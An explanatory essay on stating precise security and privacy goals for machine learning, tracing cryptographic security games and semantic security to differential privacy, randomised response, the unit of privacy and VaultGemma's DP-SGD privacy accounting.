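# Stating precise security and privacy goals for machine learning systems

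## What a security goal contains, and how encryption came to state one

In machine learning, a procedure works out a program's behaviour from examples, so a programmer doesn't have to write the rules. The resulting systems filter spam, flag malicious programs, translate text and help doctors with diagnoses. They also give attackers new targets, because the examples may include private medical records and the finished system may have been expensive to build. A security goal for such a system is a statement of what must not happen to it, even when somebody works hard to make it happen.

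The goal "the system keeps its training data private" is too vague to test. It leaves open whether an attacker may learn that a hospital's records contain more men than women, and whether the data must be safe from an employee who can copy the whole system or only from a customer typing questions into a web page. The word "secret" was similarly vague in cryptography, the study of protecting messages from eavesdroppers and forgers, until two students at Berkeley replaced it with an exact definition in the early 1980s. Machine learning researchers have since borrowed the form of that definition, with uneven success.

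### The parts of a learning system and the parts of a goal

A learning system has four parts that matter here. The training data are examples, such as programs that experts have labelled malicious or harmless. The learning algorithm turns these examples into a trained model. The model is a function determined by a long list of numbers called weights. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write it as h_θ(x), where x is the input and θ the weights. The weights stay fixed after training, and people send the model queries, which in this example are new programs. The model answers each one, often with a probability for every possible label.

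Papernot and colleagues distinguish attacks on a machine learning system's confidentiality, which expose the training data or the model itself, from attacks on its integrity, which make the model produce outputs the attacker chooses. What an attacker can achieve depends heavily on their access to the model. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers, while one with white-box access has the weights. White-box access is often hard to get, but companies do compress models and ship them on smartphones, where the phone's owner can take the software apart.

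A precise goal states four things: what it protects, the threat model (the attacker's abilities, knowledge and aims), the rule that decides when the attacker has won, and how often the attacker may win before the goal counts as broken. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and lets outside doctors query it. The hospital wants to hide whether any given patient's record was in the training data. Its threat model is a person who knows the learning algorithm, has black-box access and can send up to 10,000 queries. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether one particular record goes into the training data, and the attacker wins by correctly guessing the result. The hospital tolerates a success rate of 51 per cent, where blind guessing would achieve 50. The numbers are invented, but a tester could now play the attacker in this experiment and win or lose. A model that met this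 goal might still fail against an attacker who held its weights, since that would be a different threat model and therefore a different goal.

### Only the key is secret

In encryption, the threat model came first. Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), an article for French army officers, that a cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its method, because the enemy may steal it. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change, must stay secret. Claude Shannon made the same assumption in his mathematical theory of ciphers, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He called it "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since a user must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

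Shannon then said exactly what it would mean for a message to stay secret. Before intercepting anything, the enemy has some opinion about how likely each message is. A system has perfect secrecy if the intercepted cryptogram (the encrypted message) leaves those probabilities exactly where they were:

Pr[message = m, given cryptogram c] = Pr[message = m], for every m and c.

A sender wants to transmit a message of one bit, 1 for "attack" or 0 for "retreat". Sender and receiver have agreed in advance on a secret coin toss, also written as 0 or 1. If the toss is 0, the sender transmits the bit unchanged, and if it is 1, the sender flips the bit first. An enemy who intercepts a 1 knows that it means "attack" if the toss was 0 and "retreat" if the toss was 1. Both tosses are equally likely, so if he thought an attack was 70 per cent likely beforehand, he still does. The one-time pad does this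 for every bit of a longer message, with a fresh toss each time.

Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages, because a given cryptogram decrypts to only one message under each key, and every message must remain possible. Having a large number of keys is not enough. Simple substitution, in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, but Shannon estimated that roughly 30 letters of English cryptogram are enough to leave a single solution. Perfect secrecy therefore requires new key material as fast as users produce messages, which hardly anyone can supply.

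Shannon's definition allows the enemy unlimited time and labour. Limiting them makes short keys possible, and in the 1970s cryptographers found functions for this purpose that were easy to compute and apparently hard to reverse without a piece of secret information. The best known, RSA, rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. But such functions do not always keep a message secret. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) compares them to a handkerchief over the face: an onlooker can still recognise people he knows and see the height and hair colour of strangers. A function can be hard to reverse on random numbers but easy to reverse on English sentences. It can also hide a message as a whole while revealing every second bit, and in a card game played over the telephone, leaking a single card's suit ruins the game.

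Insecure programs often meet plausible security goals. Albrecht gives two examples in *Definitions!*, a lecture for cryptography students. The goal "the attacker does not learn the key" is met by a program that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted. The goal "the attacker does not learn the message" is met by a program that encrypts the first half of the message and sends the second half in the clear.

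Goldwasser and Micali replaced them with a goal that covers all partial information. The fuller journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), requires that whatever an attacker can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, the attacker can also compute without the ciphertext. They called this semantic security and described it as Shannon's perfect secrecy restricted to attackers with limited computing power. The definition matches what users want, but it is awkward to work with because it covers every function of the message. So they also gave a simpler condition, that no efficient attacker can find two messages whose encryptions it can tell apart, and proved that any scheme meeting it is semantically secure. Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, later gave a short proof that the two conditions are equivalent.

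### The chosen-plaintext game

Cryptographers now usually write the plainer condition as a game between an attacker and a referee called the challenger. The course handout *Formal Models for Cryptography* gives a standard version for encryption with a shared secret key.

1. The challenger picks a key at random and keeps it.
2. The attacker sends the challenger any messages it likes and receives the encryption of each.
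3. The attacker names two messages of equal length, p₀ and p₁.
4. The challenger tosses a fair coin to get a bit b, which is 0 or 1, and returns c, the encryption of p_b.
5. The attacker may request further encryptions, including those of p₀ and p₁, and then names a bit g. It wins if g = b.

A scheme that is secure in this game hides every difference between the two messages except their length. The game lets the attacker request encryptions, which real eavesdroppers can rarely do, because a scheme that resists a strong attacker also resists weaker ones.

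An attacker who has learned nothing still wins half the time, by always answering 0. The winning probability therefore has to be measured from one half, and the distance is the attacker's advantage:

advantage = | Pr[attacker wins] − 1/2 |.

Advantage runs from 0 to 1/2. The definition takes an absolute value because an attacker who wins 10 per cent of the time is as dangerous as one who wins 90 per cent, since reversing the first attacker's answers produces the second. Many authors, including Rogaway (2004) in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, instead define advantage as the probability that the attacker answers 1 when b = 1, minus the probability that it answers 1 when b = 0. This gives values twice as large, up to 1, so readers comparing figures have to check which definition is used.

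The goal needs a tolerated success rate because no scheme with a fixed-length key can make the advantage exactly zero. An attacker can guess a key at random, test it on a few encryptions from step 2, decrypt c if the guess was right, and toss a coin if it was wrong. With a 128-bit key, this gives an advantage of 2⁻¹²⁹, which is too small to matter in practice.

Deterministic encryption always produces the same cryptogram from the same key and message. The attacker names a block of zeros as p₀ and a block of ones as p₁. After receiving c, it requests the encryption of the block of zeros and compares the result with c. It answers 0 if they match and 1 otherwise. It is always right, so its advantage is 1/2, the maximum, regardless of the cipher's strength or the key's length.

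This is a real weakness, not just a result of the rules. In an example of Albrecht's, Bob asks Alice in the clear whether she likes pizza, and she sends back an encrypted yes. Bob then asks whether she wants to commit all the crimes, and she sends back the same cryptogram. An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt either reply still knows that she gave both questions the same answer. Making encryption random fixes this, because each message then has many possible cryptograms and the sender picks a new one each time. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme works this way, and practical schemes mix in a fresh random value.

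A scheme that is secure under one threat model can be insecure under another. Counter mode, a common way of encrypting long messages, combines the message bit by bit with a random-looking stream. It is secure in the chosen-plaintext game as long as the stream is indistinguishable from random bits. But if the attacker may also request decryptions of any cryptogram except c, it can flip the last bit of c, ask for the decryption of the result, and get back p₀ or p₁ with the last bit flipped. This reveals which message was encrypted, so the advantage is 1/2 again. The condition that p₀ and p₁ have equal length also matters. Albrecht gives code that compresses each message and then encrypts it with a scheme that satisfies the definition. Two messages of equal length can compress to different lengths, so an attacker can tell them apart by the length of the cryptogram, and the combined program does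 not satisfy the definition.

### Reductions and security levels

One successful attacker is enough to show that a scheme is insecure, but a proof of security must rule out all attackers, including those nobody has thought of. Cryptographers do this with a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who wins the game could use that ability to solve a problem that people believe is hard.

Goldwasser and Micali's hard problem is to recognize squares modulo n, meaning numbers that are the remainder of a perfect square after division by n, where n is the product of two large secret primes. An easy test rules out some of the non-squares. Exactly half of the numbers that pass it are squares, and no efficient method was known for telling which ones without the primes. For each bit, the sender picks a random x and sends x² mod n to encrypt a 0, or y·x² mod n to encrypt a 1, where y is a published non-square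 that passes the easy test. The receiver, who has the primes, can tell the two kinds apart. The scheme is wasteful because each bit of the message becomes a number as long as n.

Suppose an attacker can distinguish the encryptions of two ℓ-bit messages, answering 1 more often on the first by some margin ε. Changing the first message into the second one bit at a time takes at most ℓ steps, so at some step the frequency of the answer 1 must change by at least ε/ℓ. The messages before and after that step differ in a single bit. If the encryption of that bit is replaced with a number z that may or may not be a square, and the other bits are encrypted in the ordinary way, how often the attacker answers 1 depends on whether z is a square. The attacker can therefore be used to recognise squares better than chance, so if no efficient algorithm can do that, no efficient attacker exists.

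The guarantee has to be conditional. Only the one-time pad has a proof that needs no assumption, and an unconditional proof for an ordinary scheme that reuses its key would also prove that P does not equal NP, a famous open question. The reduction lets researchers concentrate on one old, well-studied problem, in this case one that Gauss discussed in 1801, instead of examining every scheme from scratch.

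The early definitions used growth rates to specify how hard an attack must be. As the key gets longer, the advantage of any attacker whose running time grows polynomially must shrink faster than the inverse of any polynomial. Rogaway, with Mihir Bellare, pressed for actual numbers for the attacker's effort and advantage, leaving users to decide how much of each is acceptable. He remarks that growth rates are of little use for many ciphers because they have one fixed size, and a trained model has a fixed size too.

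A security level in bits is a number of this concrete kind. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the levels 112, 128, 192 and 256, where S bits means that an attacker needs roughly 2^S basic operations to break the scheme. Albrecht calculates that all of the roughly 190 billion ARM chips that existed by 2020, running at two billion operations a second for a hundred years, would perform about 2¹⁰⁰ operations, less than one part in 250 million of the 2¹²⁸ needed at the 128-bit level. An attack that takes 2⁶⁴ operations and succeeds with probability 2⁻⁶⁴ is also at this level, because it would take about 2⁶⁴ repetitions, or 2¹²⁸ operations in total, to expect one success. The meaning of a security level depends on the game that defines a break, and NIST ties its requirements for newer schemes to the cost of breaking "the relevant security definition".

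### What machine learning lacks

In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a paper based on a keynote talk, Papernot (2018) compared this history with that of his own field. He argued that cryptography progressed rapidly once it had formal security games, and he credited provable guarantees and formal analysis with improving TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic. Machine learning had one comparable achievement, differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the probability of any output of a learning algorithm.

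Machine learning had only informal requirements for security in the narrower sense. A system should make correct predictions on all valid inputs, contain no coding errors that distort its results, and do nothing besides its task, which rules out hidden behaviour planted by an attacker. Papernot wrote that nobody knew how to state these requirements precisely. Researchers relied on testing, which measures average performance, but an attacker uses whatever works best against the particular system. For example, a test may show that a model memorised few of its training examples but miss one that it did memorise.

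He had some hope that the gap would close, because a learning system is already largely mathematical and so may be easier to specify than ordinary software. But he cautioned that no precise bound connects a model's performance in training with its performance on new inputs. A deeper difficulty, which the paper mentions only briefly, is that people often turn to machine learning because they cannot say what the valid inputs are. We can specify that decryption should return the original message, but nobody can specify the set of all natural photographs, let alone the right label for each.

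Kerckhoffs's principle is one lesson that carries over unchanged. Papernot lists the ways a model can stop being a black box: an insider leaks it, somebody takes apart a device that contains it, or an attacker trains a substitute on its answers. Attacks that work on the substitute often work on the original too. A goal that holds only while the weights stay secret is therefore fragile.

Papernot ended with three questions for anyone who wants to write a better definition. One was whether a single framework should cover both attackers who tamper with the training data and attackers who manipulate queries. He leaned towards yes, since a defence against one may weaken the defence against the other, and researchers had hardly studied the interaction. Another was whether the definition can be independent of the application. The most popular formal goal at the time limited how much an attacker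 could change an input's pixels, which makes sense for images but little else. So Papernot's complaint that security lacked formal goals was partly that existing goals were exact but too narrow.

The remaining question is whether a guarantee should cover the training data, the learning algorithm or both. He observed that differential privacy "is a property of the algorithm and not of the data", but that it may make sense for a security guarantee to cover the data too, because some datasets make it much harder to train a model that resists manipulation.

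It is easy to hear this as a question about what needs protecting, and it is a different one. Differential privacy protects the training data. It does so through a property of the learning algorithm. What a guarantee protects and what it is a property of can come apart in any of these systems:

| Goal | What it protects | What it is a property of |
|---|---|---|
| Winning no advantage in the chosen-plaintext game | The message | The encryption scheme, with its randomly chosen key |
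| Differential privacy | The training data | The learning algorithm |
| Correct answers on slightly altered inputs | The outputs that users rely on | The trained model |
| Resistance to copying through queries | The trained model | The service that answers the queries |

Shannon had already defined a secrecy system as the whole family of transformations that the possible keys produce. He held that the "might have been" keys matter to the enemy as much as the actual one. A single cryptogram therefore can't be called secret or exposed on its own.

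The same holds for a file of weights. A learning algorithm could ignore its training data and always output one particular file. Whoever obtains that file learns nothing about the data. Another algorithm could output the same file only if a certain patient's record is in the data, and a different file otherwise. Whoever obtains the file and knows that this second algorithm produced it learns that the patient's record was in the data. The file is identical in both cases, so no one could distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one by inspecting the weights alone.

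## Differential privacy: a limit on what training reveals about one person

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a privacy goal for statistical databases, the collections of personal records from which census offices and medical researchers publish totals and averages. He wrote that access to such a database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. With "ciphertext" in place of "database", this is close to semantic security, which Goldwasser and Micali defined for encryption five years later. Encryption can achieve semantic security, but Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that a useful database cannot meet Dalenius's goal and proposed a weaker goal that it can meet.

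### Why a useful release must teach something

Dwork gives an example in which people regard their exact height as a secret, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little on its own, but once the attacker looks up the average, he knows her height exactly. He can do this even if her record is not in the database, so leaving it out would not have protected her.

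The general proof, by Dwork and Moni Naor, turns this example into an attack on any useful release. A release is useful only if it contains something its readers could not have predicted. In the simplest case this is a single bit, such as whether a drug helped more than half of the patients in a trial, and the secret about some person is also a single bit. Somebody who knows both bits writes down 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. This note is a one-time pad encryption of the secret, with the published bit as its key. It looks like a random coin toss to anyone who hasn't seen the release, but anyone who has can use it to work out the secret. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) extends the construction to longer secrets and to releases that are only roughly accurate, so adding some noise to the published figures does not prevent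 the attack.

They concede that the person who writes such notes is "arguably contrived". They conclude that no useful release can prevent disclosure under every assumption about what its readers already know, and that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption avoids the problem because only the intended recipient has the key, so a ciphertext can inform the recipient without revealing its contents to an eavesdropper. A database has no such key, so its honest readers and its attackers see the same figures, and one person can be both.

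### Two worlds, with and without one person

Dwork's weaker goal concerns the difference that one person's participation makes. Suppose a medical study finds a strong link between smoking and lung disease, and an attacker who knows that Alice smokes concludes that she is at high risk. He would have drawn the same conclusion even if Alice had not taken part, because it rests on a fact about smokers in general, which the study was meant to find. Dwork's goal allows such conclusions, even though they may look like breaches of privacy, and limits only what depends on Alice's own record.

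The exact definition comes from a 2006 conference paper by Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) restate it in its now usual form in the journal version, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Two datasets are neighbours if they are identical except that one contains the data of one additional person. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

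Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Either neighbour can be x, so the inequality limits both increases and decreases in probability. When δ is 0, adding or removing one person can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, which is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1. A positive δ permits a small departure from this rule, but it is simplest to treat δ as 0 for now. When M is a learning algorithm, the dataset is the training data and the output is the trained model's weights.

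The limit also applies to anything people do with the output. If an insurer consults the output before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross, her presence in the data can change the probability of a refusal by at most a factor of e^ε. She may still be refused, but taking part in the study will have had little effect on the chance of that.

The definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including ones nobody would ever collect, so it is a worst-case guarantee. Its probabilities come only from the algorithm's own random choices. A deterministic algorithm can therefore satisfy it only by giving the same output for every dataset. If its output ever changes, it changes between some pair of neighbours, and the output produced on one has probability 1 there and 0 on the other.

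Some papers, including the one from 2006, use a different rule, under which two datasets are neighbours if replacing one person's record in the first gives the second. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an algorithm with a given ε under the usual rule may have 2ε under this one. Readers comparing two values of ε have to check which rule each paper used, as with the two definitions of advantage.

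### Randomised response

The simplest differentially private algorithm is a way to survey people about embarrassing or illegal behaviour, which Stanley Warner described in 1965, before differential privacy was defined. In a common version, an interviewer asks whether somebody has ever taken illegal drugs, and the person tosses a coin out of the interviewer's sight. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The answer is therefore true with probability 3/4.

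A person who has taken drugs answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who hasn't answers "yes" with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do the probabilities of answering "no". So e^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0.

Suppose the interviewer thought beforehand that the chance was even. After a "yes", Bayes' rule gives

(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4,

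so this answer cannot raise the interviewer's suspicion above 75 per cent. In general, the output can multiply the odds between two neighbouring datasets by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts out with a weaker suspicion therefore ends with a weaker one:

| ε | Factor e^ε | A suspicion of 50% rises to at most | A suspicion of 1% rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
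| ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | 3 | 75% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

The interviewer can still estimate how many people have taken drugs, because she knows how often the coins produce false answers. If a fraction p of the people have taken drugs, the expected fraction of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. With 1,000 people and 350 "yes" answers, the estimate is p = 0.2, or 200 people. The coin tosses give this estimate a standard deviation of about 27 people.

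A trusted organisation that collects the true answers can get a much more accurate result with the same ε. It counts the people who have taken drugs and adds a single random number to the total. Dwork and colleagues draw this number from the Laplace distribution, a curve that peaks sharply at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. With the right width, the curve's height falls by a factor of e^ε for each step of 1 away from zero. One person can change the true count by at most 1, which shifts the curve by at most one step, so the probability of any published total changes by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = ln 3, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 people, whether the survey covers a thousand people or a million.

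The amount of noise depends on the query's sensitivity, which is Dwork and colleagues' term for how much one person can change the answer. A count has a sensitivity of 1, but a maximum can have a very large one. For example, a single billionaire can drastically change the highest income in a town, so hiding the billionaire takes a lot of noise. Similarly, before adding noise in training, the designers have to limit how far one example can move the weights.

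### Post-processing, composition and group privacy

Three properties follow from the definition, and Dwork and colleagues prove each in a few lines. The first is post-processing, which means that anything computed from the output, without going back to the data, has at least the same guarantee. If a learning algorithm is differentially private, the guarantee therefore covers both the weights and every answer the model gives. It holds even against an attacker with white-box access, so the model's owner does not have to keep the weights secret.

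When several algorithms use the same people's data, their values of ε add up, a property called composition. If two hospitals with some patients in common each publish statistics with a guarantee of ε, a patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε. This remains true when an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, so an organisation can set a limit on the total ε in advance and stop answering when it is reached. Composition is also why the interviewer must not ask the same person the same question ten times with fresh coin tosses. Ten "yes" answers are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as likely from a person who has taken drugs as from one who hasn't.

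Many plausible definitions of privacy lack this property. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying details in it, such as postcode, birth date and sex, belongs to at least k people. Suppose two hospitals publish such tables and a woman appears in both, hidden in a different group of k people each time. If she is the only person in both groups, anyone who compares the tables can find her.

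Group privacy extends the guarantee from one person to several. Changing the data of c people, one at a time, multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε at each step, so the limit for the group is e^(cε). The guarantee is therefore weaker for a family of five than for each of its members, and there is practically none for a city. Dwork regards this as desirable, since the purpose of a statistical database is to publish facts about large groups.

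### Why epsilon cannot be negligible

In encryption, an attacker's advantage can be as small as 2⁻¹²⁹. An ε that small would make differential privacy useless, because the output would barely depend on the data. This follows from group privacy. Replacing at most n records, one at a time, turns any dataset of n records into any other of the same size. If each replacement changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε, all of them together change it by a factor of at most e^(nε), which is almost exactly 1 when ε is that small.

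With a million records and an ε of one billionth, nε is 0.001, and e^0.001 is about 1.001. Any output is then at most about 0.1 per cent more likely on one dataset of a million people than on any other. The output would therefore be almost useless for telling a healthy population from one in which everybody had lung disease. For a simple count, the noise added at this ε is typically around a billion, while the count itself cannot exceed a million.

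Goldwasser and Micali's proof also changes one message into another in small steps. Their steps should add up to almost nothing, because the ciphertext should look the same to an eavesdropper whatever the message is. A database's output, however, must depend on the data to be useful. At ε = 0 the output doesn't depend on the data, and *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) identifies this case with Shannon's perfect secrecy. Any useful ε has to be at least about 1/n, and in practice people choose values like 0.1, 1 or 8.

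The need for a noticeable ε also explains why the definition limits the ratio between two probabilities, whereas cryptographers usually limit the difference. If the definition allowed a difference of 1/n, an algorithm could pick one of the n records at random and publish it in full. Each person's record affects the output with a probability of only 1/n, so the algorithm would pass, although it exposes somebody every time it runs. Dwork and colleagues reject this as a "lottery" that sacrifices a few people each time. Under a limit on the ratio, the algorithm fails for every ε, because the output "Alice's record" has a positive probability if Alice is in the data and zero probability if she isn't.

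The parameter δ brings back a small amount of this additive slack, because some useful algorithms, including those that add noise drawn from a bell curve, cannot meet the strict version of the definition. For a dataset of n records, δ has to be far smaller than 1/n. With a million records and δ = 1/1,000,000, an algorithm that publishes one random record in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0, so someone who reads only ε would think it was perfectly private.

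Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez criticise more broadly how organisations choose ε. The inventors of differential privacy considered values up to 1 safe, but many applications have used far larger ones, sometimes above 50, to keep their results accurate. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, such a limit rules out almost nothing. Through composition, repeated releases that each had an ε of 1 or less have also reached totals of two or even three digits. The noise may still protect people, because ε is an upper limit on the leak and the real leak may be much smaller. But then the evidence of protection has to come from testing the output with attacks, and the main attraction of a mathematical guarantee was avoiding such tests. This is a fair criticism of many deployments but not of the definition itself, which at least lets anyone see how weak the promise is by computing e^ε.

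### A property of the algorithm, with a unit

Differential privacy is a property of the algorithm, so nobody can check it from one output, whereas anybody can verify that a published table is k-anonymous by counting rows. But counting rows can miss leaks that depend on how the table was made. Publishers often reach k-anonymity by blurring details, such as replacing a town with a region. Cohen showed in 2022 that if the software blurs values only as much as it must, a reader who knows this can sometimes undo part of the blurring. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, who defend k-anonymity, answer that publishers very rarely use this minimal method. They also propose a stricter definition, under which an intruder who knows the procedure must have at most a 1/k chance of linking a record to the right person. This makes the procedure part of the definition, much as in differential privacy.

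The guarantee also needs no assumption about what the attacker knows or can compute. He may know every record except Alice's, or know both candidate datasets in full and wonder only which one the algorithm used. He may also learn more later, or have unlimited computing power. Encryption with short keys, by contrast, relies on the belief that some problem is hard to solve. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2006 that their condition on neighbouring datasets is equivalent to a form of the older goal of semantic security, in which an attacker who knows all the other records can change his estimate of any fact about the remaining one by at most a factor of e^ε.

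But the inequality is incomplete until somebody specifies the unit of privacy, which is what counts as the additional "person" in a neighbouring dataset. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (De Fondeville, 2026), a guide from the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, lists individuals, households and single records among the possible units. The choice can matter more than ε. Suppose a hospital's database has one record per visit and the hospital promises ε = 0.1 per record. For a patient who came once, the factor is 1.11. Under the same promise, a patient who came 50 times has 50 records, which gives a total ε of 5 and a factor of 148.

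For a language model, the unit may be a short sequence of text, a document or everything that one person wrote. Developers can add noise during training to meet the definition for any of these units, but a larger unit requires more noise for the same ε.

### The argument about related records

Group privacy covers changes to several records at once. Some researchers have argued that related records also undermine the promise to a single person. Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011) raised the problem, and *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) discusses an example in the spirit of their work, in which Ada and her son Byron both consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Byron inherited some of his genes from Ada, so if both join, the published result would draw on two records that contain information about her health.

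The effect grows with the size of the family. Suppose that Ada has nine relatives in the survey and that, for simplicity, either all ten of them have the disease or none do. The organisers publish the number of cases with noise for ε = 0.5. One record can multiply the odds by at most 1.65, which would raise a 50 per cent suspicion to 62 per cent. But the true count differs by 10 between the two possibilities, so the odds can grow by a factor of e⁵, or 148. A neighbour who knows about the family and started with a 50 per cent suspicion may end up 99.3 per cent sure that Ada is ill.

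Several papers concluded from such cases that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records, or an attacker who already knows all the records but one. Others replied that it assumes nothing. Tschantz and colleagues trace the dispute to two meanings of the phrase "changing one person's data".

In the first meaning, we compare cases in which Ada's record happens to be positive with cases in which it happens to be negative. Statisticians call this conditioning and write it as Pr[output | D = d], where D is Ada's record. Her relatives' records also differ between these cases, so the comparison mixes the influence of all ten records. In the second meaning, somebody changes only Ada's record in the file. This is an intervention, as in a randomised experiment, and is written Pr[output | do(D = d)]. Differential privacy limits the effect of the intervention to a factor of e^ε, however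 closely the records are related. It limits the conditional comparison in the same way only if the records are independent. If they are related, the output can correlate strongly with Ada's record even when changing her record alone has little effect.

The survey of Ada's family illustrates the causal promise. If she stays out and her nine relatives take part, the count still differs by 9, and the neighbour can still become 98.9 per cent sure. If she also takes part, he can become 99.3 per cent sure. She has good reason to be unhappy with the survey, but withdrawing would hardly have helped her.

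Tschantz and colleagues also distinguish Ada's record from her health. If a scientist could give Ada the disease before Byron's birth, the change could affect the published result through both her record and his, and the effect could be twice as large as ε allows for one record. The guarantee therefore limits the effect of changing her record, not the effect of changing her health. They connect this to McSherry's distinction between "secrets from you", which you handed over, and "secrets about you", which other people's data may reveal.

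I find no gap in this reply as an account of what the definition promises.

Differential privacy does not meet Ada's wish, but Dwork's impossibility result shows that no useful survey could fully meet it. The organisers can partly meet it by treating the whole family as the unit of privacy and adding ten times as much noise. De Fondeville's guide draws the same boundary as Tschantz and colleagues. It covers the confidentiality of data that somebody has collected and leaves aside what others could infer about a person who never took part.

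The boundary is harder to justify for text. Ada chose to hand over her survey answers, but a hundred colleagues may each have an email containing her phone number, and a language model may train on all of them. If the unit is one email, the guarantee for all hundred emails together has a factor of e^(100ε) instead of e^ε. Defining the unit as everything one person wrote does not help her, because a different person wrote each email.

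## VaultGemma: a language model trained under a stated privacy limit

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with about one billion weights. Its developers applied differential privacy to all of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. Anyone can download the weights, so the privacy guarantee has to hold against attackers with white-box access.

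### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Ordinary training goes through the text in batches. For each sequence in a batch, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to make the sequence more probable. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights a small step in that direction. This procedure doesn't limit how far one unusual sequence can move the weights.

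The standard private version is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, break each step of training into parts:

1. The program picks a batch at random. Every sequence enters with the same small probability, independently of the others.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each sequence and clips it. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C and keeps its direction.
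3. It sums the clipped gradients and adds a random number to each coordinate of the sum. These numbers come from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
4. It divides the noisy sum by the batch size and updates the weights.

Clipping fixes the sensitivity, which is the most that any one sequence can change the sum, at C. The developers therefore know how much noise they need to hide any one sequence's contribution.

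*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a noise multiplier of 0.614, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and 100,000 training steps. Noise of this size gives little privacy by itself. Suppose an attacker sees the noisy sum of gradients from one step, knows every other gradient in the batch, and thinks Alice's sequence is as likely to have been in the batch as not. Her sequence can shift the sum by 1/0.614, or about 1.6, standard deviations of the noise, so the attacker could guess correctly whether it was there about 79 per cent of the time.

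Most of the protection comes from the random batches. Google's training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so Alice's sequence has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch. It takes part in about four of the 100,000 steps, and the attacker doesn't know which four.

Google's accounting software then adds up what all the steps reveal by tracking the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability with Alice's sequence and its probability without it. This loss is close to zero in almost every step, so the simple composition rule, which adds the worst case of every step, would give a uselessly large total. The software derives ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ from the distribution of the total loss over the whole run. The calculation assumes the attacker sees the noisy sum from every step, but real attackers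 have only the final weights, so the actual leak is probably smaller.

This δ is about one over the number of sequences, which is large enough to permit the lottery that publishes one random record in full. DP-SGD doesn't fail this way, because its δ comes from the tail of a Gaussian distribution. The same training run also satisfies the definition with a somewhat larger ε and a much smaller δ. But readers can rule out the lottery only because they know how the model was trained.

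Small details of the procedure can also invalidate the calculation. Wang and colleagues point out that many published analyses leave out the division in step 4. If neighbouring datasets differ in size and the program divides by a number that depends on the size, the scale of the noise differs slightly between them. The difference is tiny for one weight but adds up over many. Wang's team audited single training steps of four published methods on small datasets and measured more leakage than the usual analysis allows. VaultGemma's analysis instead treats two datasets as neighbours if one has a blank sequence, with a gradient of zero, where the other has a real one. Both datasets then have the same size, so dividing by a fixed number reveals nothing.

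### Seven copies of a document

The unit of privacy is one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a 5,000-token document is spread over at least five units, while several short posts may share one. They also sampled more heavily from sources they considered better, so a single document could enter the training data up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three. Each copy counts as a separate unit.

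By group privacy, ε is at most 14 for seven copies, which lets a suspicion of 1 per cent rise to 99.99 per cent. The δ grows too, because the factors for the other copies can multiply the slack allowed for one. The standard bound on δ for seven copies is 7 × e¹² × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. For twelve copies, the formula gives a δ above 1, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

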